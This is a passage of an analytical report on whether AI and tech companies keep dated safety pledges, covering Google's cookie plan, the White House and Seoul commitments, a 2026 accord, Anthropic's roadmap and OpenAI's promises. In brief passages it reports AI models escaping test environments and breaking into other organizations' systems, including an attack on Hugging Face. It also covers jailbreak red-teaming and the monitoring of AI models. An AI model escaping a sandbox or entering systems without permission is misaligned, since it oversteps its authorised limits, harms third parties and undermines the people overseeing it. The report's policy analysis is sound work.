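Google's cookie pledge had an early deadline, depended on outsiders and threatened advertising income. Any of these could have caused the first postponement. Google's public explanations don't show which one did, because a company has more reason to mention technical problems and requests from its partners than lost revenue.

Two cases suggest that neither a conflict with revenue nor heavy dependence on outsiders is necessary for a long delay. Microsoft had no obvious revenue at stake in its old email login and was still more than two years late. Facebook controlled developers' access to its users' data and, if the FTC is right, was still more than three years late. But these companies and promises differ in many other ways, and two or three cases are too few to measure how much each factor matters.

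Internal documents would be better evidence of why a pledge slipped. If engineers privately expected a project to take four years when the company promised it in two, the public date was not an honest mistake. If they also expected two years, optimistic scheduling becomes a more likely explanation. The revenue explanation would be stronger if the technical work was already finished and managers approved a delay after seeing a new forecast of lost sales.

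### When delay is the right decision

Keeping a promise on time can do more harm than breaking it. IAPP reports that Google replaced FLoC, its early substitute for cookies, after revelations that FLoC could help identify individuals. If Google had kept its original schedule and relied on it, the company might have replaced one privacy problem with another. The Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group, argued that removing cookies without a tested replacement would have threatened competition. Advertising companies had an interest in that argument, but the UK's competition regulator had similar concerns.

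Microsoft's first email delay is also easy to defend. Cutting off organizations' email early in the pandemic could have done serious harm, and Microsoft kept disabling the old login for organizations that did not use it. A delay is easier to defend when the problem was hard to foresee and the company did as much as it safely could in the meantime.

A justified delay still counts as late, but the reason matters for judging the company's good faith. Letting the company alone decide what counts as a good reason is risky because it benefits from the delay.

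Economists faced a similar difficulty after Kydland and Prescott's work. Strict rules would stop governments from breaking their promises, but also from responding to unexpected events. Several countries instead gave control of monetary policy to independent central banks with stated goals for prices. A company could likewise list in advance the conditions that would justify a delay, and let an independent body decide whether they had been met.

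## AI commitments made to governments

Since 2023, AI companies have made three main rounds of safety commitments to governments. The first, at the White House in July 2023, had almost no deadlines, and the companies later gave public evidence for only about half of their promises. In the second, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and nine did so on time. The third, at the White House in September 2026, got its first deadlines in early December, and none has arrived yet.

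### The eight promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Each company made eight promises:

- test its models by attacking them, which is known as red-teaming, using both staff and outside experts
- share information about risks with other companies and with governments
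- protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who has them can run the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a sound recording or image
- publish reports on what its models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
- do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
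- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about AI

The July version covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could release weaker models without testing them. For the September signers, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best, so the commitments could apply even to a company well behind the leaders.

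The White House said the companies would start immediately, and the companies said they intended to continue until regulations covered the same issues. The commitments had no deadlines for completion. The closest thing to a deadline was the promise to publish reports for each major new model. Like the later AI Elections Accord, the commitments had no penalties, and the White House created no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

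### What the signers disclosed

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signers. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording, such as whether a company has a program for detecting threats from its own staff. They gave a company a point for each "yes" they could support with its own public documents as of 31 December 2024, and did not count leaks or press reports.

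Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises, a problem researchers also have with election manifestos.

The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely from one promise to another:

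| Promise | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Show that content came from AI | 92% | Many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only 5 reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real power |
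| Share information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had a suitable arrangement with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk the promise named |
| Work on major problems and education | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 companies scored zero |
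| Protect model weights | 17% | 11 companies scored zero |

The 17 percent average for model weights depends on Palantir's score, which is zero in the paper's text but full marks in one of its charts. Full marks would raise the average to 23 percent. This inconsistency largely explains why the overall average is 52 percent in Wang and colleagues' published abstract and 53 percent elsewhere.

A zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight promises was to publish information, so a company could guard its model weights carefully, say nothing about it and score zero. It might have good reason to stay silent, since describing security measures can help attackers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that at least one company got each of the three points for model weights, so some disclosure is possible. Most of the zeros are therefore closer to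 "no outcome reported" than to failure. If every point awarded reflects a promise kept, the true share kept is between 52 and 100 percent.

Wang and colleagues awarded some of the points generously, however. The eight companies that made audio or image models averaged 84 percent for marking AI content, not 92. Companies also got credit for a constructive step even when they did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. Companies have commercial reasons to describe what their models can do, and would probably have done so without the promise.

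The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signers averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the September group. These are nearly the same finding, because the July signers were the forum's six members and Inflection, which scored 37 percent. One company is weak evidence, but Inflection's low score suggests that signing early mattered less than whatever the forum's members have in common, such as their size.

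Some companies have published their own accounts of how they kept the promises. Salesforce cited its program that rewards people for reporting flaws, but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. Anthropic lists each of its commitments on a web page beside the actions it took, which makes its claims much easier to check but doesn't prove that the actions were sufficient.

A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks without human help, a related ability. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, but not jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules.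 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often with weak measures.

A company can score well on red-teaming and still do it badly. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks because its documents covered all the right risks, but Transformer cites a Washington Post article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said the company had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. Scores based on documents can show that a test took place, but usually not whether the company allowed enough time for it.

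### The Seoul deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were easier to check. Nine of the signers had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

The companies' main promise in the Seoul text was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The deadline applied only to publishing the framework, not to the conditional commitments about future models that it would contain.

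The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the signers shortly after the 10 February deadline. It found that ten of the 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

A simpler test is whether each company had published a framework at all:

| Position at the deadline | Companies | Outcome |
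|---|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Kept on time |
| Had published only a draft | xAI | Kept late, in August 2025 |
| Had published no comparable framework | The other six, including Mistral | No outcome reported |

By this test, nine of 16 companies, or 56 percent, kept the promise on time. By the Midas Project's stricter test, six did, or 38 percent. Meta was one of those that passed only the first test. The stricter test is reasonable, because the companies had promised particular contents as well as a document. But it requires more judgment, and the Midas Project campaigns to hold companies to their promises. The group considered the risk thresholds vague even in the frameworks from OpenAI and Microsoft.

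Both rates overstate the deadline's effect, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published their first frameworks before they signed and so had already done most of what they promised. Of the 13 companies that still had to write a framework, six (46 percent) published on time.

The deadline seems to have influenced when companies acted. Five of those six published in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Students behaved similarly when Buehler and colleagues gave them different deadlines for the same exercise. The chance for publicity at the summit may also have attracted companies.

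### xAI's late framework

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, which gave it until May. It published the final framework in August, including a numerical threshold that a model had to meet before deployment.

The pledge counts as kept about six months late. If each deadline is counted separately, xAI missed two. The draft does not count as meeting the February deadline because xAI itself had said that it needed revising, and a company that can meet a deadline with a draft has little reason to finish the work. A more lenient reading could accept the draft as a published framework and treat the February deadline as met.

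xAI may have delayed because of what the policy would require later, since a company that publishes a threshold gives outsiders something to hold it to. It may also have given the work a low priority. The dates alone don't show which of these explanations is right. The usual explanations for delay fit this case less well, because xAI did not have to wait for customers to replace old equipment, as Microsoft did with its email logins, and writing a policy takes few resources.

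### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company that promises to publish a report with every major model has to keep that promise at each release. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but did not publish a safety report with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent violation of the commitments Google had made at the White House and in Seoul. Google had still not published the report when their article came out on 9 April.

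Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It said it considered the March launch experimental and would publish a model card, a short document describing a model and its safety tests, when the model became generally available. It released a brief model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

Google's explanation has some basis in the wording of the White House promise, which covered major public releases and set no deadline for the reports. A company could reasonably say that an experiment is not a major public release. But people outside Google were already using the model, and they faced the same risks whatever Google called the release. If calling a release an experiment is enough to postpone a report, a company can decide for itself when the promise applies.

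In Seoul, Google had also promised to explain whether and how governments and other outsiders helped assess its models' risks. When Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer. The Seoul text allowed companies to withhold sensitive details from the public, but a yes or no answer would have revealed very little.

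Other companies had similar problems that year. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool, and critics said Meta's report on Llama 4 was too short and lacked detail. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued that companies that couldn't produce these reports in time were releasing models too quickly. The companies may instead have had the results and been slow to write them up, which would be less dangerous, but outsiders can't tell which is true until they see the report.

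### One agreement with two names

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a new set of commitments. The document is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), and some news reports use that name (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*; Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*; Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

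Both names refer to the same agreement, with the same date, signers and contents. Basu describes it as one page, but Mascellino counts a second page of signatures. The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House listed as SpaceX in December. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier rounds, did not sign.

Each company promised what the agreement calls four layers of controls and audits:

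1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

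The concern about break-ins had a basis in real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. The companies therefore made these promises under strong pressure, which may be weaker by the time the promises come due.

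Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that no one announced a way to enforce it. The document says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The chief executives of Anthropic and Meta, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, each described the agreement as a start.

### The first deadlines

The September agreement contained no dates. The companies and the government's AI task force set dates on 3 December 2026, and the White House published them that evening. The table below follows the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and notes what outsiders could use to check each promise.

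| Deadline | What each company promised | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether it announces a team, though it may only rename an existing one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether it or the auditor confirms the appointment |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
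| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless it publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether it confirms that the committee met |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the deadlines cover four goals. The table has five rows because the internal controls have two deadlines, one for the plan and one for the standards.

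One of the five promises is weaker than the others because it is worded only as an aim. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, so a company whose committee never met could say that it had tried.

The companies also set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, keep its promise on time, and still have no audit results a year later. To judge whether the third layer works, outsiders would need to know what the auditor can examine, when it will report and whether the company has to respond.

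The companies gave themselves 28 days for the first three promises and 59 days for the other two. If they meet these deadlines, as Google met a similarly short one for its 1 percent cookie test, that will be weak evidence that they would meet a harder deadline set a year ahead.

### What had happened by early December

Before the companies set their deadlines, the government had made most of the visible progress. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had formally adopted its charter in mid-October. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Counting from the task force's 15 October meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027, after all the companies' deadlines.

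At that meeting, the task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Two of its tasks bear directly on the companies' promises. A group of officials is to work on the September agreement, and another official is to build a system for companies to warn the government about break-ins, jailbreaks and other problems. The White House said the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

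For the companies, setting the dates was the main step. All five promises were still open on 5 December, and a company that had already hired an auditor would have finished early.

The new deadlines fix one weakness of the 2023 commitments, which had none. Wang and colleagues also recommended that commitments state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report regularly to the public. The four layers don't require either. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and a company could keep every promise in the agreement without publishing them. Researchers scoring the agreement in 2028 would then have the same problem as Wang and colleagues, who often could not tell whether a company had failed to act or had just not disclosed what it did.

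### The scores

The first row has no outcome because the 2023 promises had no deadline. The Seoul signers share a row, as the signers of the US software security pledge did. The score for Google's report assumes the report was due when the model launched, although the promise did not include that deadline.

| Pledge | Announced | First deadline | What happened | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
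| 16 companies: eight White House commitments | July 2023, with later signers | None | Public evidence for about half of the 30 parts by the end of 2024 | Not applicable | Not scored |
| 16 companies: publish a safety framework | May 2024 | 10 February 2025 | 9 published on time, and xAI published in August 2025 | About six months for xAI | 9 kept on time; 1 kept late; no outcome reported for 6 |
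| Google: publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2023 | Launch in late March 2025 | Short model card in mid-April 2025 | About three weeks | Kept late (arguably on time) |
| Six companies: form a team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap | 3 December 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due | None so far | Open |
| Six companies: set minimum standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting | 3 December 2026 | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due | None so far | Open |

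## Dated safety goals that AI companies set themselves

Anthropic published a list of dated safety goals in February 2026 and has kept a public log of changes to it. By early December, six of the goals had come due. Anthropic met three on time and probably a fourth, finished another over four months late, and delivered only part of the sixth. It also finished a seventh goal early.

OpenAI has not published a comparable list, but several of its deadlines are public. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very capable AI, then disbanded the team doing that research within a year. In September 2026 it announced that it had automated some of its own research by the date it had given. That month it also filled a board seat before a deadline in its agreement with California's attorney general.

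### How Anthropic's roadmap works

The list, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, came with a revised safety policy that Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February. The first version had eight goals on security, misuse, the behavior of Anthropic's models and public policy, with deadlines from six weeks to about 16 months ahead. Anthropic has since added two security projects and two policy goals, bringing the total to twelve.

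Anthropic describes these as goals rather than commitments and warns that they may change. They still fit the definition of a dated pledge, because most of them state what the company "will" do and by when. Anthropic hopes that public dates will be a "forcing function" that gets many departments to work together. It also says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't carry the goal out.

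The roadmap is better evidence than the lists of broken promises that advocacy groups have compiled, because Anthropic wrote down every goal before anyone knew how it would turn out. Anthropic's *Previous goals* archive keeps the old wording and target dates of goals it has finished or changed, so outsiders can score a goal against its first deadline without searching for old versions of the page.

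The main weakness is that Anthropic grades itself. Several of the results are internal reports or systems that outsiders can't inspect, and the public roadmap leaves out some details to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the complete version, so many people could notice an overly generous grade, but they aren't independent of the company.

### The goals due in April and July

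Two small goals were due on 1 April 2026. One was for Anthropic to write an internal report on how long it should keep customers' data. Many customers have an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished the report on 29 March.

According to the summary of this goal, Anthropic would use the report to set new goals. The detailed version gave it six weeks to either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May, within the six weeks, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't, explaining that it was already working on a major data-retention project and that a public deadline would not help. That argument is odd because the roadmap is based on the idea that public deadlines help. But the detailed wording allowed Anthropic to decline, so the goal counts as kept on time.

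The other April goal was to choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects and set a timeline for each. Anthropic reported in its log on 2 April that it had done this, without saying when, so it was at most a day late. It probably chose the projects before 2 April, since it also announced the data-retention report that day, four days after finishing it.

The next goal was to publish a set of ambitious policy proposals by 1 July. The document that met it, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), is dated June, although the log entry marking the goal as met is dated 8 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the framework's main proposals, including fines tied to a company's global revenue.

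Anthropic's promise to publish proposals for managing AI risks "globally" counts as kept on time. Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government, but it invited other countries to adapt the recommendations, and the original goal did not require a separate plan for each country.

### Two security prototypes

In April, Anthropic chose two security projects meant to prepare it for the world's most capable attackers. One is a small imitation of its working systems under extreme security, including isolated networks and physical protection, to see how much such measures would slow its staff down. The first phase, due on 15 May, was only an inventory of what the company would need and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines.

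Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It had decided to put the same people and resources into fixing many smaller security weaknesses first. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years.

A typing error made this delay harder to follow. Anthropic's May roadmap listed 15 September as one of the project's dates, but the log on the same page listed 30 September. Anthropic corrected the error in July. Anyone who had noted only the 15 September date would have counted a second postponement that never happened.

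In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had made the inventory and built prototype environments, but had not focused on the physical security controls. Strictly speaking, the first phase didn't require those controls to exist, so the goal counts as kept, though 138 days late. Someone who scores the whole project as Anthropic described it would instead call the goal narrowed.

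Anthropic gave itself 43 days for this phase and took 181, more than four times as long. Microsoft took about three times as long as planned to shut off its old email login. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which set the work aside for something it considered more urgent. But a company with too few security engineers always has to delay something, so outsiders can't easily tell a change of priorities from a failure to carry out the plan.

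The other project is a way to check that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, which could expose intruders who secretly altered the model. Anthropic promised a prototype by 30 September, and its archive lists it as completed that day. The prototype runs on the systems that serve real users. Anthropic also began attaching digital signatures to the output passing through its internal systems, which has already revealed one harmless fault.

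Anthropic then renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", arguing that the old name suggested too narrow a method. The new name implies a weaker guarantee, because something can be verified with high confidence without being proved. The goal still counts as met on time because the deadline was for a prototype, and Anthropic built one.

### The early red-teaming goal

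Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, filters meant to catch requests and answers about things like biological weapons. It pays members of the public to find jailbreaks that get past these filters. Anthropic set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all of these people combined.

Anthropic finished on 6 October, almost three months early. It tested an automated system on eight questions from its public reward programs with each of three generations of classifiers, making 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the public programs had taken weeks or months.

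This is the most detailed evidence Anthropic has given for any of its goals, though it doesn't cover everything promised. Beating the best submission on each question isn't quite the same as matching everyone's combined ability, because hundreds of people may find a greater variety of jailbreaks. The comparison also used only the biological weapons classifiers, although the goal mentioned chemical weapons too. Anthropic plans to publish more details. It judged its findings more substantial overall, which was the test it had set, so the goal counts as kept on time.

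### The goal on Claude's constitution

Claude's constitution is a public document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. Under the goal, due on 1 October 2026, Anthropic would keep the document up to date and check a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with it. Anthropic would also test whether its models behaved as the document describes, partly through interpretability, which means studying what happens inside a model. It would then thoroughly test its own evidence, probably by seeing whether its methods could detect models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

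In July, Anthropic reworded its promise to update the public document. Originally, Anthropic had 90 days from an internal change to publish the update. Now the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new version, even if only its own staff use that model. If Anthropic changed the document internally on 1 January and deployed the first model trained on the new version on 1 June, the old deadline would be 1 April and the new one 30 August.

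Anthropic called this a clarification. The new rule is a weaker promise because it can give the company months of extra time. There is still a good argument for it, since it matches the public document to models in use.

Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the deadline. It said the document was up to date and that interpretability had become an important part of its model assessments. It had tested its evidence on deliberately misaligned models, but less than it had intended. It had stopped the routine checks of training data because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

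This goal counts as narrowed. Stopping a redundant check may be a sensible use of people's time, and Anthropic was open about it. Still, a check meant to catch rare problems can be worth running even if it usually finds nothing. Unlike the other goals that had come due, this one required a continuing practice, as most content pledges do.

### Stated confidence and results

Anthropic stated how confident it was about four of the seven goals it has finished or retired. It gave separate estimates for three parts of the constitution goal, so there are six to compare with results:

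| Goal or part of a goal | Stated confidence | Result, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Write the data-retention report | High | Finished three days early |
| Choose security projects | High | Done by the day after the deadline, and probably on time |
| Constitution: assess models by methods other than interpretability | High | Done, but with less testing of the evidence than intended |
| Constitution: use interpretability in the assessments | Moderate | Done |
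| Constitution: update the document and check training data | Moderate | Document updated, but routine checks stopped |
| Automate red-teaming | Moderate | Finished almost three months early |

Anthropic fully delivered two of the three items in which it had high confidence, and two of the three in which it had moderate confidence. So far, its stated confidence has not predicted which goals it would meet. Six estimates are far too few to show that this will continue, and three of them concern the same goal.

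Anthropic also stated its confidence in meeting the goals in words instead of percentages, so nobody can say how many misses would show that it was overconfident. If "high" meant 90 percent and "moderate" meant 60, it should expect to miss about one in ten of the first kind and four in ten of the second. The two goals with a clear "high" were also easy, and Anthropic had given itself only about six weeks to meet them.

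The archive contains no confidence statement for the delayed security project, the inference prototype or the policy proposals. Anthropic's confidence statements would be more useful if they included one for the security project.

### Anthropic's open goals

Five goals were still open in Anthropic's roadmap in late November 2026:

| Deadline | Goal |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Publish a proposal on how governments can help independent evaluators get deeper access to AI companies |
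| 1 January 2027 | Build a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, starting with some cyberattacks |
| 1 January 2027 | Keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to look for threats and suspicious behavior |
| 15 January 2027 | Publish a proposal for policies on the pace of AI development, or explain why not |
| 1 July 2027 | Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements |

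The two policy goals will be the easiest to check, because they require published documents. The one due in January is almost impossible to fail, since Anthropic can meet it by explaining why it has no proposal. To check the other three goals, outsiders will depend mostly on what Anthropic tells them.

The roadmap no longer contains a dated goal on making models behave as intended. Anthropic has retained only the 90-day rule for updating the constitution, and says it is still considering which goals would be most useful.

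Some of the dates may also be too late even if Anthropic meets them. Anthropic thinks its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-level research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. But the security improvements aren't due until July 2027, even though Anthropic delayed another project to speed them up.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

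In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Beyond this pledge of computing power, the company hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years, but said that success wasn't guaranteed.

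OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced they were leaving. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers repeatedly rejected its requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous, but Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent.

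The wording makes it hard to judge whether the pledge was kept. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the second reading, a share of 1 or 2 percent in the first year would not have broken the pledge.

OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company. Because the pledge covered only computing power secured by July 2023, it becomes easier to keep as the company grows. If OpenAI had ten times as much computing power now, the full pledged amount would be 2 percent of its current supply.

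The four years end in July 2027, so the pledge is formally still open, but OpenAI appears to have dropped it. The company has not published figures showing progress, and it disbanded the team that was the most obvious recipient of the pledged computing power.

A conflict with other uses of OpenAI's chips is a more likely explanation for this outcome than dependence on outsiders, because OpenAI decided how to divide those chips. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Internal politics probably mattered too. Kahn's sources said the team lost its most influential advocate when Sutskever withdrew from the company's work after voting in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. But one of them said the shortage had begun earlier.

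### The automated research intern

According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in the autumn of 2025 that the company would have AI systems able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced AI researchers by March 2028.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using a little over three days of AI agents' work for every day of human work.

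Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, as one would expect for an intern. But "research intern" is vague enough to allow several definitions, and a stricter one could have led to a different result.

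This date is useful for comparison, but it was a prediction, like a product launch date, and not a dated pledge.

Both OpenAI goals involve an automated researcher. The superalignment team wanted to build one that could help make more powerful systems safe, and OpenAI now says that its automated AI researcher could also do safety research. OpenAI has therefore kept the part of the plan that also speeds up its other work, but there is no public sign that it ever set aside the promised share of computing power for safety.

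### The agreement with California

OpenAI's deadline for a board appointment came from a legal agreement. The company restructured in October 2025, leaving a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a for-profit company. The two had almost identical boards, so the people responsible for the nonprofit's mission were also responsible for a business with investors. Only Zico Kolter, the chair of the nonprofit's safety committee, sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's.

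The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) required that, within a year of OpenAI's restructuring, at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit board. It also assigned any dispute to a California court. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same requirement in Delaware, whose attorney general also reviewed the restructuring.

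OpenAI left the position unfilled for ten months. In July 2026 it added two directors, but appointed each to both boards. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, pointed out that the requirement was still unmet.

On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board. The Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he counts as a nonprofit-only director, and OpenAI met the deadline about seven weeks early. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported instead that he would join both boards, which would not have met the requirement for a nonprofit-only director.

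California's text refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean that someone already on both boards in 2025 had to give up a seat. Delaware's version omits the word, and even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. But it argues that OpenAI did the minimum, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. It also suggests that the timing had more to do with publicity. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

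The agreement also requires the company to report publicly, at least once a year, on progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first report around October 2026, but the agreement gives no date for it, so this duty is harder to score than the board appointment.

### The scores

The last two rows are for comparison, because one is a prediction and the other a legal duty. Anthropic's five open goals are in the earlier table.

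| Goal | Announced | First deadline | What happened | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: data-retention report | February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March | None | Kept on time |
| Anthropic: choose security projects | February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Reported done on 2 April | One day at most | Kept on time (possibly a day late) |
| Anthropic: policy proposals | February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Published in June | None | Kept on time |
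| Anthropic: first phase of secure research environment | April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Finished on 30 September, with little work on physical security | 138 days | Kept late (arguably narrowed) |
| Anthropic: inference prototype | April 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Finished on 30 September | None | Kept on time |
| Anthropic: Claude's constitution | February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, partly delivered, retired in October | Not applicable | Narrowed |
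| Anthropic: automated red-teaming | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 | None | Kept on time |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for superalignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | Team disbanded in May 2024 | None so far | Open, but in practice apparently dropped |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 | Announced on 6 September 2026 | None | Met on time (not a pledge) |
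| OpenAI: second nonprofit-only director | October 2025 | Late October 2026 | Appointed on 9 September 2026 | None | Met on time (legal duty) |

Six of Anthropic's goals had come due, and it met three or four of them on time, or 50 to 67 percent. This count excludes the red-teaming goal, which Anthropic finished early. That goal was one of three due on 1 January 2027, and none of the three could be late yet, so counting only the finished one would raise the upper figure to 71 percent and make Anthropic's record look better than it is.

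The OpenAI rows don't give a rate, because they list only a few well-known cases. For example, they leave out Media Manager, a tool OpenAI promised to creators who wanted a say in whether the company trained AI on their work.

### Whether the kind of deadline mattered

OpenAI met its one capability date and its one legally backed date, while the safety goals had mixed results. Companies may take the first two kinds of date more seriously, and would have reason to meet them more often, since they profit from better AI and can end up in court for breaking a legal agreement.

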